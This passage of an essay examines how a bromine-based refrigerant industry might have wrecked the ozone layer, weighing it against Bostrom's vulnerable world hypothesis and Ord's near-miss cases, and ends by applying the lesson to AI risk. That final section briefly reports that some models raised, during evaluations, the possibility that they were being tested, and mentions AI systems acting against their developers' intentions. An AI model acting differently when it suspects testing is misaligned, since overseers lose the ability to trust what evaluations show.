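t = τ × ln F

The next table gives the time from a complete stop in 1980 until equivalent chlorine returns to 2 ppb. Douglass and colleagues expect the real atmosphere to reach that level, and the Antarctic hole to close, around 2060.

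| Substitutes | Peak (ppb) | Years to return to 2 ppb |
|---|---|---|
| Halon-1301 for both CFCs | 25 | about 230 |
| Halon-1211 and CF2Br2 | 14 | about 40 |
| Exact twins: CF2Br2 and CFBr3 | 11 | about 6 |

The longer times are probably too long, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which would break up the gases sooner. But old refrigerators and foams would have kept leaking, and air takes several years to circulate through the stratosphere. People might also have broken the ban. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that the decline of CFC-11 slowed after 2012, partly because of new emissions from eastern China.

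The effect of a delay on recovery time therefore depends heavily on the compound. At 10% annual growth, every seven years of delay would have doubled the amount of halon-1301 in the air and added about 50 years to the recovery, compared with less than two years for CF2Br2.

### How bad it would have been

Less ozone means more of the ultraviolet light that burns skin, by roughly this rule:

new UV ÷ old UV ≈ (new ozone ÷ old ozone)^−1.2

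Losing a fifth of the ozone raises the ultraviolet that causes sunburn by about 30%, and losing two-thirds nearly quadruples it. People came close to experiencing an increase not far below the smaller figure. According to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*, without the Montreal Protocol the UV Index would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live.

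More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and eye damage, including cataracts. Most of the cancers would have appeared decades after exposure, so they would have given little early warning and would have continued long after a ban. But people can protect themselves with clothing, shade and glasses, and farmers in the high Andes already live under sunburn-causing ultraviolet at least twice as strong as in a northern European summer. The Andean comparison somewhat understates the danger, because ozone loss lets through proportionally more of the shortest wavelengths, which do the most damage to DNA.

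Plants and plankton can't take shelter so easily. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed estimate for land plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. They combined models of ozone, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, and assumed CFC use kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulations, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century than they would have with the treaty. That left an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, enough for another 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. Eos reports a 30% drop in the carbon stored in vegetation.

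Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* gives a larger figure of 2.5 °C for the total extra warming. Most of that comes from the CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases. Bromine compounds would still have led to the damage to plants, but not to this warming, because far fewer molecules would have done the same harm to ozone.

*Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, from a UN Environment Programme panel, states that those plant figures are uncertain and correspond to a rise of about 400% in biologically effective ultraviolet over the century. Nobody has grown forests or crops under such conditions for decades. A later assessment by the panel, *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems*, concluded that most species tolerate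 today's ultraviolet, but that the extremes of a world without the treaty would probably have exceeded their limits and greatly reduced the productivity and diversity of life on land. That would have been catastrophic for food supplies, even if some crops coped.

At sea, the evidence comes mostly from much smaller changes. Raymond Smith and his colleagues sampled the water under the Antarctic ozone hole in 1990 and estimated that the hole had cut plankton growth by at least 6 to 12%. Water filters out ultraviolet light, so the harm is greatest near the surface.

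None of this is evidence for human extinction. Life began before the ozone layer existed, although *UV-Protective Compounds in Marine Organisms from the Southern Ocean* suggests that early cells may have had to stay in dimly lit parts of the ocean. One commenter in *Is this true?* read the simulations as implying a lot of skin cancer and plant die-off, "but not the apocalypse". That is a fair reading of the plant study, which still leaves about 70% of the carbon in vegetation at the end of the century. The study also assumes that people keep increasing production through decades of worsening damage. Young, in a university press release quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, hoped that the world would never have gone that far. A famine severe enough to wreck the economy would also have cut production, but halon-1301 already in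 the air would have kept destroying ozone for generations.

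## What writers on existential risk and AI infer from the example

Existential risks are risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse with no recovery. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the field's fullest account of technological luck. It mentions neither Crutzen nor bromine, although the example would have suited its argument well. Bostrom uses CFCs in one endnote as the starting point for an imagined climate disaster, and in another he counts the Montreal Protocol as a success.

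### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom doesn't credit careful policy for this, writing, "We have just been lucky." People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

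His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization if they could. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

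The paper describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from causing it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
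| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and ordinary use sets it off | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Bromine refrigerants would have started out as Type-0. For this type, Bostrom requires that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, so the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating. Refrigerator makers around 1930 easily meet this condition, because they wanted to replace gases that poisoned people, and a world government would have wanted the same.

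Bostrom's own historical case is less clear-cut. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, give or take 2. They assumed that only the isotope lithium-6 would contribute, but lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the atmosphere could catch fire and scientists had overlooked that as easily as they overlooked lithium-7. But he concedes that this may not be a pure Type-0 case, because the Manhattan Project's leaders might have accepted a known 1% risk of ending life on Earth for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. His strange-matter example mostly avoids that problem but, according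 to analysis, has a negligible chance of happening. Bromine would have given him a case with well-established chemistry and no arms race.

Castle Bravo is better evidence in one respect, because scientists did the calculation and got it wrong, whereas nobody had done one for bromine, so there is no error to point to. The closest equivalents are in the real history of ozone, such as the experts who ruled out any harm from nitrogen oxides and Lovelock's "no conceivable hazard". In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*, Solomon recalls that a few early researchers were delighted to find CFCs accumulating in the air, because the gases made a good tracer for its movements.

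Once chemists had found the cause, the problem would have become Type-2b, with millions of people each doing slight damage with a refrigerator or a spray can. Bostrom thinks the world needs much stronger global governance to be safe from such problems in general, but governments dealt with the real ozone problem without it. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) credits the treaty's design. Countries that stayed out could not buy the controlled chemicals from members or sell members goods made with them. A fund that had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023 helped poorer countries switch to substitutes.

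The bromine case therefore gives little support to Bostrom's main remedies, stronger policing and stronger global governance. While a danger is hidden, nobody knows what to police. By his own definition, better coordination would not have prevented a Type-0 disaster, only shortened the last stage, after scientists had established the danger. The case fits better with his proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. If industry had used bromine compounds, the outcome would have depended almost entirely on whether scientists understood the threat to ozone before the products came into use.

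### Would it have counted as devastation?

About 4 billion people were alive in the mid-1970s, so Bostrom's 15% threshold equals about 600 million deaths. As a share of population, he notes, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Skin cancer and cataracts would not have killed nearly that many people, so whether ozone loss would have reached the threshold depends on how much it would have reduced the food supply.

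If the world had used the shorter-lived bromine compounds and stopped making them in 1980, it would have lost about a fifth of its ozone. That would have been a public health disaster, but probably well short of Bostrom's threshold. If it had used halon-1301 and kept increasing production, and the ozone layer had taken two centuries to recover, harvests might have failed on a large enough scale to meet the threshold, though there is little evidence on how crops respond to that much ultraviolet light. The economic threshold is just as high. Bostrom puts the fall in world GDP during the Great Depression at 15% or less, and most of it was over within a few years. Bromine might have met his definition of a black ball, but on the more likely assumptions it would have done great harm without meeting it.

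### A near miss, or only an imaginable disaster?

When Drum told the story in *Mother Jones*, he set it beside Petrov's false alarm. The philosopher Toby Ord opens *The Precipice* (2020) with a similar episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship was dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine's captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and he refused.

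That was a near miss in the ordinary sense, because nearly every step towards the launch had already happened and one man stopped the last one. Nothing comparable happened with bromine. Midgley's group listed it as a possible element, but no company is known to have come close to using it in the world's refrigerators.

Ord estimates that the crisis had a 10 to 50% chance of ending in nuclear war. He then warns against treating that as the chance of the end of civilization, because a war might not have gone that far. The same care applied to bromine gives a chain of three probabilities:

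P(devastation) = P(bulk use of bromine) × P(cause found too late, given bulk use) × P(devastation, given both)

If these were, for illustration, 5%, 50% and 20%, the result would be 0.5%. Someone who believes, as Plumer did, that chlorine and bromine were interchangeable would put the first figure at 50% and get a result of 5%. Most of the disagreement about how lucky humanity was is about that first figure, which depends on industrial history and hardly at all on atmospheric chemistry.

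Crutzen's other version, in which chlorine behaves like bromine, avoids the industrial question but runs into a difficulty that Bostrom noticed when he imagined a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. He realized that civilization could probably never have arisen on such a planet, because carbon dioxide levels in the distant past were about ten times today's. He suggested basing a less remote scenario on CFCs, which don't occur naturally in significant amounts. Their effects could have been far worse without changing anything that happened before people made them.

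The same reasoning counts against the chlorine version. Natural gases supply the stratosphere with about 500 parts per trillion of chlorine. If each chlorine atom did as much damage as a bromine atom, with an alpha of 60, this would equal 500 × 60 parts per trillion, or 30 parts per billion, of equivalent chlorine. That is close to the level at which the "world avoided" simulation had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The ozone layer would have been thin long before CFCs existed, and life on land would have evolved under it, if it evolved at all. This version therefore describes a planet with a different history and much less ozone for CFCs to destroy. The bromine version largely avoids this problem because so little bromine reaches the stratosphere naturally.

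The chlorine version still works as a point about ignorance, because chemists in 1930 didn't know how much natural chlorine was up there.

### Choosing the example afterwards

One can imagine a worse version of almost any harmful product. Industry has made thousands of chemicals, and someone who looks back over them knowing which properties turned out to matter will always find a few frightening counterfactuals. Crutzen chose his example after two decades of research on those properties.

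The outcome could also have been better. Fluorine does virtually no harm to ozone, so there would have been no ozone hole if industry had gone straight to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chlorine-free gases that later replaced CFCs. Industry instead relied on chlorine, which harms ozone more than fluorine does but less than bromine, so the choice was neither very lucky nor very unlucky. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, even HFCs would not have been a harmless "white ball", since some of them warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide.

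People also tend to make stronger claims about examples like this as they pass them on. The online discussion *Is this true?* began with a post by Tyler John claiming that earlier use of CFCs would have ended most life on Earth. Commenters pointed out that sunlight keeps making ozone, so the layer would have thinned to a new equilibrium rather than vanished. John thanked them and called his thread "half-baked". Meanwhile, a comment on the May 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives about the risk of extinction had linked to the discussion.

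Hand-picking examples would invalidate an estimate of how often inventions come close to causing disaster. It does much less to weaken Crutzen's point that a product can pass every test anyone thinks to run and still threaten the whole planet. One case is enough to show that, and the real history of CFCs provides it.

Defenders of the argument from luck can also answer the objection about price, since chlorine was both cheaper than bromine and less harmful to ozone only by chance.

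### What one escape says about the next technology

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord explains how much humanity's survival can prove. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower.

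Synthetic chemicals have been in mass use for about a century. Even if they had carried a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over that time, which is Ord's figure for all existential risks over the coming century, the chance of avoiding one would have been five in six. Having survived CFCs is therefore almost no evidence that the next invention is safe. Readers of Crutzen's story can easily forget that it is also little evidence of danger.

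The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the long natural record doesn't show that new technologies are safe. Natural processes produce arrangements of matter more or less at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, whereas engineers deliberately search for those with unusual properties. For example, the ozone layer had lasted for hundreds of millions of years without being exposed to a significant amount of CFC-12.

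Nielsen also invents a planet with a hidden danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a protective coating of oxide. The inhabitants have hardly ever seen fire and would find the idea of a planet-wide one absurd. But someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would then spread the fire by pulling more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. Nielsen hasn't worked through the chemistry in detail, but the example is useful as the reverse of the ozone case. The inhabitants' ignorance keeps them safe until somebody learns enough to light the fire, whereas people using bromine would have damaged the ozone layer unknowingly, and research was the only way to stop it.

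The two cases support opposite policies. Nielsen writes that taking Bostrom's hypothesis seriously has made him doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should go on forever. Someone reasoning from the ozone story would more likely want extra, early funding for basic research.

Nielsen also argues that a thing's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. The urn metaphor obscures this because each ball has one fixed colour. Halon-1301 is a useful gray ball in aircraft fire extinguishers, but it might have been a black ball if it had been used in every refrigerator.

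Other writers put less weight on luck. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, treats Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning as a moral model of how scientists should foresee hazards. Beard and Bronson, in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, write that humanity was lucky to survive the past 75 years, but that the story has not only been about luck. The ozone history supports both views. Because chlorine destroys ozone less effectively than bromine, chemists had more time to act, and Molina and Rowland used it well. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, they could have done equally good work and still been too late to prevent serious damage.

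The argument from luck is most persuasive when applied to monitoring, because monitoring is cheap. Dobson's worldwide network had about a hundred instruments. On the illustrative figures above, a 0.5% chance of 600 million deaths amounts to 3 million deaths on average, so a network that halved the chance of finding the cause too late would have saved an average of 1.5 million lives. The case for such a network would hold even if bulk bromine use had been ten times less likely.

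### Carrying the lesson over to AI

Writers on AI risk cite the actual history of CFCs and the ozone layer, but nobody seems to have applied Crutzen's bromine counterfactual to AI in print. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses CFCs as an example of an accident, in which well-meaning developers cause harm without realizing it. It distinguishes accidents from deliberate misuse and from AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. It also states that the ozone hole threatened all life on Earth, which goes well beyond the evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares CFC-based appliances, which harmed people who had no part in making or using them, with AI's data centres, whose emissions could do the same.

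The CFC case most closely resembles AI in what people test for. Midgley's group tested for toxicity and flammability, the known faults of older refrigerants, neither of which had anything to do with the stratosphere. AI developers also test mainly for harms that someone has already thought of. Nielsen observes that there are no real experts on artificial superintelligence, and that people from each field see their own kind of problem in it. Economists think about jobs, for instance, and security researchers think about new vulnerabilities. The danger to ozone fell into a similar gap between the expertise of refrigeration engineers and that of the few scientists who studied the upper atmosphere.

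AI products also resemble CFCs in spreading before anyone understands their full effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says AI systems increasingly control infrastructure and financial markets, while much of the industry keeps the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software. Many effects must therefore be measured after release, and someone has to examine the measurements. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, NASA's satellites had recorded the Antarctic ozone loss before Farman reported it, but quality-control software flagged the low readings as errors, and they sat in the archive for years. An AI company could log strange behaviour by its systems and overlook it in the same way.

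The differences between the two cases matter more, however, because people have been debating the main worry about AI for years. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord put the chance that humanity loses control of its future to AI this century at about 10%. He multiplied a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that people then fail to stay in charge. Bostrom discusses a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a problem, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Coordination would help with such a race, but it would not have helped with bromine before anyone knew of the danger. The bromine story is a better model for side effects of AI that nobody has thought of yet.

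Developers can also test an AI system before releasing it, whereas nobody in 1930 could have tested what a refrigerant would do to the stratosphere. But developers learn less from a test if the system can recognize it, and some models have generated text during evaluations raising the possibility that they were being tested. Dobson's ozone measurements did not have this problem, because ozone absorbs the same light whether or not anyone is measuring it.

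The ozone problem was also easier to solve because manufacturers could keep what was useful about CFCs and drop what was harmful. DuPont had argued for years that substitutes for CFCs were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. With AI, the general ability that customers pay for is also what worries critics. Alignment researchers are trying to make that ability safe, but they have no finished substitute. On the other hand, a company can immediately shut down a harmful model on its own servers, whereas halon-1301 would have stayed in the air for generations. It can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded.
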